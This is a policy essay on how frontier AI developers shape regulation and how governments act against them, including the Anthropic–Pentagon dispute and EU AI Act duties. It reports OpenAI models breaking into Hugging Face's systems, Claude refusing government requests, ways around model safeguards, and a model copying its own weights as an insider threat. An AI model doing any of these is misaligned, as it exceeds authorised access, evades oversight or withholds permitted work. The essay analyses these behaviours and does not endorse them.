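The best argument that the spending still bought something is that it deters legislators. Gautam Mukunda writes in a Bloomberg opinion column that every American politician now knows the industry will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes (The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*). If a legislator quietly drops a bill for this reason, no count of wins and losses will include it. I don't think this argument can be dismissed, but the midterms must have made the threat less frightening. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate contest in June after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency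 bill, and he made AI super PAC money a campaign issue (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). The industry also seems to doubt that voters are on its side, since the networks avoided talking about AI. One Leading the Future advertisement in Texas called its candidate a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

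### Draft text, staff, threats and summits

Companies can also influence a law by helping to write it. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials the year before to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 from automatically counting as "high-risk" under the AI Act. The text that the European Parliament approved that month didn't automatically classify them as high-risk. Google and Microsoft had asked for much the same thing, so the result can't be attributed to OpenAI alone. The match between the companies' requests and the text suggests that lobbying had an effect, though lawmakers sometimes agree with a company because they think it's right.

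People move in both directions between developers and the bodies that check them. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute later became CAISI, and its current name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Few people outside the companies know how to evaluate a frontier model, so a testing body that refused to hire from them would have few good candidates. But an official who expects to work for a developer later may be gentle with it now, though neither of these moves shows that this happened.

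Developers can influence rules by threatening to withhold their products, which costs less than lobbying but works only if officials believe the threat. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and the EU later passed the Act. Meta went further in 2024 and kept new Llama models that handle both images and text out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. A company that leaves Europe also loses its European customers, so the threat works better against a small market than a large one.

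Company leaders also have direct access to heads of government. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended the 2026 G7 summit in France, where, in Mukunda's account, governments treated them "like peers". Mukunda argues that power is zero-sum, so the executives' presence leaves less power for elected officials. I think this goes too far, since a government can invite someone to a meeting and ignore their advice. But smaller companies and advocacy groups don't get to make their case there, and the summit is a good example of what Wei and colleagues' experts meant by status.

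### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's two attempts at a frontier AI law show company influence through a whole legislative process. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to keep the ability to shut such a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's attorney general could have sued violators.

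OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, and in August 2024 the legislature made several of them. It dropped a planned new regulator and narrowed the state's power to penalise a company before harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost, not on whether people used them in risky settings.

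Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It dropped the earlier bill's bans on risky releases, shutdown requirement and audits. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying. Lobbying probably contributed, but Newsom had just vetoed the stronger version, which also gave Wiener good reason to ask for less.

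While the legislature was considering the bill, OpenAI tried to add another way to comply. On 11 August 2025, its head of global affairs wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the Code, and it already worked with CAISI, so it would have met California's requirements from the start without doing anything new. The second option was especially generous, because a developer negotiates such an agreement itself and can decline to sign one.

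Lehane made a reasonable argument for the idea. He pointed out that federal bodies, unlike states, can run tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. He also argued that inconsistent standards would burden American companies, while Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws anyway. California didn't adopt the proposal, but SB 53 includes a narrow, similar provision that lets state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting.

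A year later, in August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). About a month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

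Given the timing, OpenAI may have learned from the incident that models can do damage before release, or it may have wanted to look responsible to regulators and investors after an embarrassing summer. Its federal proposal from June offers some support for the first explanation, because it asked for incident reports only about "deployed models". The incident exposed that gap, and OpenAI then asked the state to close it. OpenAI had also already paid for the new safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it would have welcomed a rule that made its rivals pay for similar ones.

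### How company policies became the template

Safety frameworks began as company documents. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. That month, companies at the Seoul summit pledged to write such policies. The EU then asked for them in its Code of Practice, and California made them compulsory for large developers through SB 53. New York and Illinois have passed related laws.

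Lawmakers had clear reasons to like basing laws on developers' own safety frameworks. Companies had already tried the frameworks, so they could hardly call them impossible, and lawmakers didn't have to work out dangerous-capability tests themselves. The approach also suited the companies, because such a law mostly requires the largest developers to keep doing what they do and to do it honestly. The developer still chooses many of the details, including what level of capability counts as too dangerous.

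The clearest case of industry influence on the content of the rules required very little lobbying. Developers had already made promises of their own, and California legislators used them as a model. Whether this counts as capture depends on what the state would otherwise have done. The public got a weaker law if SB 1047 would have passed, but if nothing would have passed, the public gained because the companies' promises became enforceable.

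### What developers propose now

OpenAI set out its plan for a federal law in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026). It calls the approach "reverse federalism", in which states try out rules and Congress then adopts the common core. OpenAI names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the foundation. Developers would have to evaluate severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents, protect unreleased weights and hire an outside auditor every year. CAISI would test the most capable models before public release. In return, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

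Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI's role would be to "conduct evaluations and recommend mitigations—not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, and then make its own decision. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Mandatory testing would start only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. OpenAI does want CAISI to be a permanent institution with sufficient funding, special hiring powers and access to classified computing. But if Congress passed this law and then gave CAISI too little money, developers would face few state rules and little federal testing, which would be much safer for them than for the public.

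In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would give the government more power over frontier developers. They would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block training it considered too risky, though Amodei opposes a general pause. A developer with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

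More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had made a related request in July 2026, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They weren't speaking for their companies, and their request was more modest than Amodei's plan because they asked for the means to slow down but left open when to use them. The letter is still useful evidence because employees at rival companies don't share a single commercial strategy, though many own shares that would lose value if development slowed.

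### Do these rules protect the incumbents?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and a technology investor, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December 2026. The charge is that big developers support rules because they can afford to comply and their competitors can't. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat quoted by Earle, said, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's August request could create a "moat" around established firms, because safety staff, monitoring tools and review committees cost a start-up proportionally more.

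Regulation can favor large developers over smaller ones, but existing laws weaken this effect. California's revenue test spares a typical start-up the heavier duties, and an annual audit costs little compared with building a frontier model. In 2025 Lehane also asked for smaller developers to be exempt. Kimura's warning depends partly on the rules eventually covering more companies. Kimura also thinks the protections may be both necessary and helpful to OpenAI.

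Amodei's proposal is harder to judge. A government power to block training could badly hurt a newcomer if the established companies helped design the tests. But the waiting period would hurt the company with the strongest model most, because it couldn't use that model to build a successor and its rivals would have time to catch up. The wait would also restrict the AI-assisted research that Anthropic's own business plan relies on. The waiting period is therefore hard to explain if Amodei's aim is only to keep competitors out.

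Using "capture" for every rule that a company supports is also a problem. Wei and colleagues' experts mostly feared the opposite outcome, in which the industry gets weak rules or none. Leading the Future's campaign for light regulation and a national override fits that fear at least as well as Amodei's plan fits Sacks's fear, so critics who worry about capture should worry about both outcomes.

### How to tell sincere support from self-interest

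Companies nearly always have mixed motives, and nobody can be certain what a chief executive intends, but some behaviour is much more likely from a company that means what it says.

One test is whether a company supports rules that would burden it more than its rivals. The waiting period passes this test, at least while Anthropic is at or near the front. OpenAI's 2025 request fails it, because commitments OpenAI had already made would have counted as compliance with state law. Its August 2026 request partly passes, because the new duties would be a real burden, but OpenAI had already taken on much of it.

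Spending should also match public statements. Anthropic's roughly does, since it says it wants stronger safeguards and gives money to a group that campaigns for them. The match is less clear for OpenAI. In June 2026 it named the RAISE Act as part of the foundation for a federal law. That same month, a super PAC partly funded by its president, Greg Brockman, finished spending $8.1 million to defeat a lawmaker who helped write the act. Brockman donated his own money, and OpenAI isn't responsible for everything he does with it, but a lawmaker trying to work out what OpenAI wants could reasonably consider his donations as well as the company's statements.

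A developer's private lobbying would be better evidence of its position on a bill than its public statements. If companies had to publish the amendments they send to legislators, anyone could check whether a developer that praises a bill in public is asking for exceptions in private. Federal lobbying disclosure rules don't require this. The *Time* report on OpenAI's EU lobbying was valuable mainly because it showed what the company had privately asked for.

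The most demanding test of a developer's support for a rule is whether it lasts when the developer's position worsens. A developer probably believes in a waiting period if it backs one while leading and still backs it after falling behind, when it needs its newest model to catch up. Anthropic has been a public company only since November 2026, so its shareholders haven't yet had much chance to object.

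## Can governments overrule a frontier developer?

Governments can act directly against a developer, as the US government did twice in 2026, both times against Anthropic. The Pentagon tried to make the company drop two restrictions on how the military could use its Claude models, and blacklisted Anthropic when it refused. Then, in June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two new Claude models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The two cases suggest that a government can stop a developer from doing something far more easily than it can force the developer to do something it has refused to do.

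### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin found that the Pentagon had not treated these restrictions as a security risk before the dispute. It had granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

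In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon's offer to stay within the law didn't settle the matter, because it wouldn't rule out uses the law fails to cover.

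The Pentagon also had reasonable grounds in principle, because elected leaders and their appointees, unlike a software supplier, answer for military decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

But Anthropic's veto was weaker than that suggests, because the restrictions were only a contract term. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow them.

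### From ultimatum to blacklist

The negotiations had been polite for months, and then fell apart within two weeks:

- On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise the Pentagon would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.
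- On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused.
- On 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump told every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon got six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and forbade anyone who does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
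- On 3 March, Hegseth signed the formal designation.
- On 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".
- On 9 March, Anthropic sued in two courts.

Hegseth's order to contractors could have hurt Anthropic much more than losing the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, and Anthropic takes in billions of dollars a quarter. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the US military, and they also supply Anthropic's computing power and sell its models. If they had obeyed the order literally, Anthropic could hardly have stayed in business. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the order.

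More than a hundred business customers still contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's measures. The company told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two procurement laws. Both allow the Pentagon to exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", roughly the risk that someone will tamper with technology the government depends on. Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court, and the courts disagreed. The table draws on Lin's order and on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

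| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early order | Designation blocked on 26 March | Designation left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by two votes to one |

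Lin's order of 26 March was a preliminary injunction, which lasts only while a case is going on. It blocked the section 3252 designation, the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. Its judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during an armed conflict.

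In practice, civilian agencies could go back to using Claude, and military contractors could use it for work that didn't involve Pentagon systems. The Pentagon could still keep Claude out of those systems and out of contractors' work on them.

Lin gave the main ruling in August without a trial, because the important facts weren't in dispute. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for public statements that the First Amendment protects. Hegseth first threatened a designation after the disagreement had reached the press. In the four-page memo that was the government's whole justification, Michael attributed part of the risk to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the designation, and that section 3252 is about covert sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on contract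 terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own regulations, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was the under secretary for research and engineering.

The Pentagon's account of the danger changed during the case. Michael first argued that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it can't access a model once the military has installed it, and the government didn't rebut the evidence. The Pentagon then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a later version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same.

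Anthropic lost one claim. It had argued that the president had no authority to order a government-wide ban, but Lin held that it hadn't proved this. A president who gave proper notice and wasn't trying to punish speech might therefore be able to impose a similar ban lawfully.

On 3 September, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". This was probably correct, though it sounds like defiance of Lin's decision, because the section 4713 designation was still in force and only the D.C. Circuit could overturn it. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) contrasted the announcement with Lin's decision.

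### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed

The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation three weeks later. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

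The wording of the laws probably explains some of the difference. Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Lin didn't think a stubborn supplier was one. Section 4713 refers to "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product, which fits a domestic company more easily.

Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, also warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Anthropic can't reach an installed model, but that doesn't remove this risk, because a model that has learned to refuse certain requests can refuse one at a bad moment without anyone at Anthropic acting. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

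There is less evidence for this risk than the majority's language suggests. Lin examined a case from 2025 in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, not the version Anthropic makes for national security work, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The Pentagon also tests each new Claude model before using it. Testing can't find every unexpected refusal, whichever company made the model.

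The D.C. Circuit's ruling could matter to many other suppliers. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA isn't neutral, since it filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but a contractor reading the decision would have good reason to wonder which contract terms it can safely refuse. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which backs the administration's position, argues by contrast in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

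Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the court hadn't ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal in the San Francisco case.

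A court victory may come too late for Anthropic to win back the Pentagon as a customer. By 11 September, the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, with a target of October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### The export order of 12 June

The Commerce Department's order affected far more people than the Pentagon's designation. On 12 June 2026 the government told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for anyone who wasn't a US national. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone.

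The order's wording is the most likely reason Anthropic switched the models off. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. An online service can usually tell which country a customer is connecting from, but not the customer's citizenship. Many people also use Claude through their employer's software, so Anthropic may not know who they are. Breaking export law can be a crime, and checking every user's citizenship would have taken time, so switching the models off was the only quick way to be sure of complying.

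Anthropic called the order an "export controls directive" and said it cited national security authorities. The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Press reports attributed the order to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which suggests that its legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

That act lets the Commerce Department send a company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The letter takes effect without a public rule, and the government doesn't publish it. Commerce has often sent such letters to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. The connection to Claude would presumably be that a model with weak safeguards could help someone build such a weapon.

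In the chip cases, the company could stop supplying a named buyer and keep selling to everyone else. This order covered nearly everyone outside the United States and millions of people inside it, a breadth Just Security calls unprecedented. The order was also a sharp change of policy. In May 2025, the administration had announced that it would rescind a Biden-era AI export rule because the rule would burden American companies, and its executive order of 2 June 2026 had praised the removal of constraints on AI developers.

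Only Anthropic publicly described the safety problem. It said that the government was worried about reported ways of getting around the models' safeguards, and that these weaknesses were minor and also found in other companies' models. Anthropic had an interest in playing them down. The comparison with other models doesn't settle much, because a weakness in the safeguards matters more when the model can do more harm. But if the problem was common, the government should have explained why it acted against one company. Some observers suspected that the Pentagon dispute had made Anthropic a target, but nobody outside could test that suspicion without published reasons.

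Anthropic restored partial access on 26 June, two weeks after the order, and full access returned later. Just Security had urged the Commerce Department to say publicly what the threat was and how to resolve it. Other developers also needed this information, because they could face the same order if they shared the weakness.

### How much the government could stop

The export order is the best evidence that a government can stop a frontier developer within hours. Anthropic had built and tested the models and decided to release them, and one letter undid the release on the day it took effect. This suggests that developers do not have the last word on who can use a model. The February ban was nearly as quick. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the afternoon of Trump's post, and the General Services Administration suspended it on a platform that serves many agencies.

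Courts can't match that speed. Anthropic won the preliminary injunction 17 days after filing its lawsuits, and it waited more than five months for Lin's main ruling. A two-week shutdown can be partly over before a judge has considered it. Export decisions are also unusually hard to challenge because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agency actions, though a company can still bring constitutional claims.

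But Anthropic kept both restrictions, and the military turned to other suppliers. Hegseth could stop the Pentagon from using Claude but couldn't get it on his terms. This offers limited reassurance to someone who worries about autonomous weapons, because a rival may accept the terms that Anthropic refused, leaving Anthropic with control over its own product but little control over what the military does.

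Anthropic's revenue rose in both the second and third quarters of 2026 despite the blacklisting. Lin had blocked the most damaging measures by the end of March, so this growth doesn't show that the original measures were harmless.

### How much the government needed Claude

Several facts suggest that the government was also bargaining with a supplier it needed. In the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave the Pentagon up to six months to stop using a product he had just declared a security risk. Trump threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it didn't help during the transition. Lin pointed to Michael's "very close" email, which Michael sent two days after writing that the company was an unacceptable threat.

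Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April. Ten days later, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use the model. At the time, the Pentagon was defending its designation of Anthropic in court. Parts of the government therefore probably did not see Anthropic as a likely saboteur.

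The government's dependence on Claude explains its interest in a deal better than it explains the result. The Pentagon had other vendors and needed about seven months to replace Claude in classified work. That delay is a nuisance during a conflict, but the dependence was temporary. The government would be in a weaker position if only one company had a capability it badly wanted, as Anthropic perhaps did for a while with Mythos Preview. Hegseth would also have had a much harder choice if all the leading developers had refused the same two uses.

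The government's need for Anthropic also doesn't seem to have protected the company in June, when the Commerce Department acted against it about two months after the White House talks. Different parts of a government can want different things from the same company, so it may be too simple to treat the government as a single party to this bargain.

### Laws that Congress wrote for other problems

The government mostly relied on laws that Congress had passed for other purposes. Congress designed section 3252 to stop hostile actors from planting faults in military systems. "Is informed" letters usually deal with particular buyers. Frazier (2026) makes a similar point about section 4713 in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling while congressional records describe different threats. No federal statute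 set out when officials could make a company withdraw a frontier model, what evidence they needed, or how the company could get it back on the market.

The government's actions also look improvised. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures on a Friday, and Michael wrote the justification the following Monday. The Pentagon told congressional committees that milder measures weren't available, but didn't discuss any. Hegseth's boycott had no legal basis. The June order went further than any earlier export letter, and the public never saw its terms.

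This reading fits more of the facts than the other two, and it partly explains why the government could move so fast. Officials who don't have to publish reasons, consider milder measures or hear the company first can act within a day. A proper statute would probably slow them down a little, but their orders would be more likely to survive in court, and companies could know in advance what would trigger an order.

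Lin's ruling makes improvised orders riskier for the government, because a judge may look behind the words "national security" to what officials said and did, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes them safer. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the Pentagon will have an established power to exclude a developer that insists on limits the department dislikes. In its rehearing request, Anthropic warned that American companies could then face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). But this power would cover only the Pentagon's own systems and those that contractors run for it, so officials couldn't use it to take a dangerous model away from the public.

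### Other ways to overrule a developer

Ordinary procurement is probably the safest method legally. Both of Lin's orders left the Pentagon free to pick another vendor. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth had already ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Such a clause affects every company that wants the military's business, and the Pentagon can use it without accusing anyone of sabotage, but a developer can still refuse the contract.

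The Defense Production Act of 1950 might prevent a developer from refusing to supply the government, because it lets the president make companies prioritise orders needed for national defence. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, but Lawfare reports that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of that week. Using the act would have meant arguing that Claude was essential to national security, which would have been awkward while also calling Anthropic a security risk.

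It's also unclear how far the act would reach. Ordering Anthropic to sell its existing model without two contract terms would resemble an ordinary forced sale. Ordering it to train a new model that refuses less would require its engineers to make something the company objects to, and would raise much harder constitutional questions.

Governments can sometimes get what they want from a developer by asking, as the US government did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A request is quick and leaves nothing for a court to review, but it works only as long as the company agrees. After what happened to Anthropic in June, a developer might not feel entirely free to refuse.

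Governments outside the United States influence frontier developers mainly by controlling access to their markets. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority, enforcing a general privacy law, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The authority published its reasons and a list of changes, and OpenAI made enough of them to restore service. The EU as a whole is a much larger market than Italy, and its AI Office can now order a developer to withdraw a model. To control how a developer trains its models, and not just where it sells them, a government needs other tools, such as US controls on the export of advanced chips.

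## What does European Union law require of a developer, from training to use?

The EU has little direct control over how a company in California trains a model, but it can set conditions for selling the model in Europe, and some of these apply during training. These conditions are in the AI Act, where Article 51 determines which models pose systemic risk, Articles 52 to 55 set out the duties, and Article 56 covers codes of practice.

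Every provider of a general-purpose model has the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which are mostly about documents. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also notify the Commission under Article 52 and manage the risks under Article 55. The provider of the 200-billion-parameter model described earlier, which took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, has both sets of duties.

| Stage | Every general-purpose model | Extra duties for systemic risk |
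|---|---|---|
| Planning | Copyright policy (Article 53) | Notify the Commission (Article 52) |
| Training | Technical documentation (Article 53) | Assess and reduce risks, secure the model (Article 55) |
| Before release | Public summary of training content, documents for downstream providers (Article 53); EU representative for foreign companies (Article 54) | Evaluate the model, including attempts to make it misbehave (Article 55) |
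| Use | Keep documents current, cooperate with the authorities (Article 53) | Report serious incidents, keep managing risks and security (Article 55) |

### Notifying the Commission

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP, so the deadline can fall before training starts, under the European Commission's *Article 52* (official text as of July 2026). The notification must include the compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

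The company can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, according to the Commission's guidance. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the company hears of the decision. A company that contests its classification would therefore be wise to comply while it waits.

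The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if the provider has not notified it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The provider must then wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must give new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets.

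### What every provider owes

The European Commission's *Article 53* first requires a developer to document how it trained and tested its model and how the model performed. This technical documentation also covers the model's architecture, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The developer gives it to the AI Office only on request. Companies that build on the model receive a separate set of documents without having to ask.

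The copyright policy is about training data. EU law generally lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has reserved the right to refuse. The provider must use up-to-date technology to find and respect these reservations.

The public sees only one of these items, a summary of the content used for training. The Commission published a template for the summary on 24 July 2025 (Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*).

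Under Article 54, a company based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it sells the model. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation and answers the AI Office's questions, so the office has a contact in the EU even if the developer has no branch there.

Providers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documents or appoint a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk, so releasing the weights of the example model would not free its developer from any of these duties.

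### From Article 55 to a procedure

Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. It doesn't specify how much testing is enough or who should decide that a risk is acceptable.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts who chaired the drafting groups, fill in much of this in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. A company that signs the chapter agrees to roughly the following procedure.

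The company must write a framework that describes how it will assess risks, when during training it will run quick tests, and what safeguards it will need as its models become more capable. The framework must also estimate when the company will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any it has now. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy.

**Identify the risks.** Signatories must always consider four:

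- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

They must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

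To analyse the risks, the company collects outside information, such as research papers and records of past incidents, and tests the model. Some of the testing must be open-ended, because a fixed set of questions can miss abilities that nobody expected. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros, or a word like "moderate", which is much harder for anyone else to check.

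For each of the four risks, the company sets a limit by defining tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one has to be above the model's current level. For instance, a company might set a cyber tier at breaking into a well-defended network without human help. The company must also leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimate the model's abilities or someone gets around its safeguards.

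The company may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures, such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, and then repeat the assessment. This resembles the ban on risky releases in California's failed SB 1047, except that here the company itself decides what counts as too risky.

The company files a Model Report with the AI Office, explaining why the risks are acceptable and what could make that explanation wrong. The report includes the company's test results, at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs from each relevant test, any reports from outside evaluators, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

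The simplest way to meet the requirement to assign responsibility is to have a board committee oversee risk management, while the executives who run research and products manage the risks from their own work. A different executive, who runs neither, monitors them. An internal auditor or someone in a similar role checks the whole arrangement for the board. This separation is meant to keep the person who wants to launch a model from being the only one who judges whether it's safe.

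The security rules require a company to protect its model against at least insiders and "non-state external threats", which Samwald and colleagues define as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A foreign intelligence service could spend far more, but companies have to prepare for one only if they expect that threat. Insiders include the model itself, which might try to copy its own weights elsewhere. A model is exempt if anybody can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

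### A calendar for the example model

Suppose the company realises on 1 March 2027 that its model will pass the threshold, and wants to release it in the EU on 1 October:

- By 15 March, it notifies the Commission.
- By 12 April, four weeks after notifying on the last possible day, it has approved its framework. The AI Office must have access within five business days.
- During training, it runs its quick tests and secures the weights.
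- Before 1 October, it completes the full risk assessment.
- By 1 October, it submits the Model Report. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, on 22 October, but the company must send an interim version without delay.
- By 1 April 2028, it updates the report, if the model is still among its most capable and has changed.
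- By 1 October 2028, it reviews whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it.

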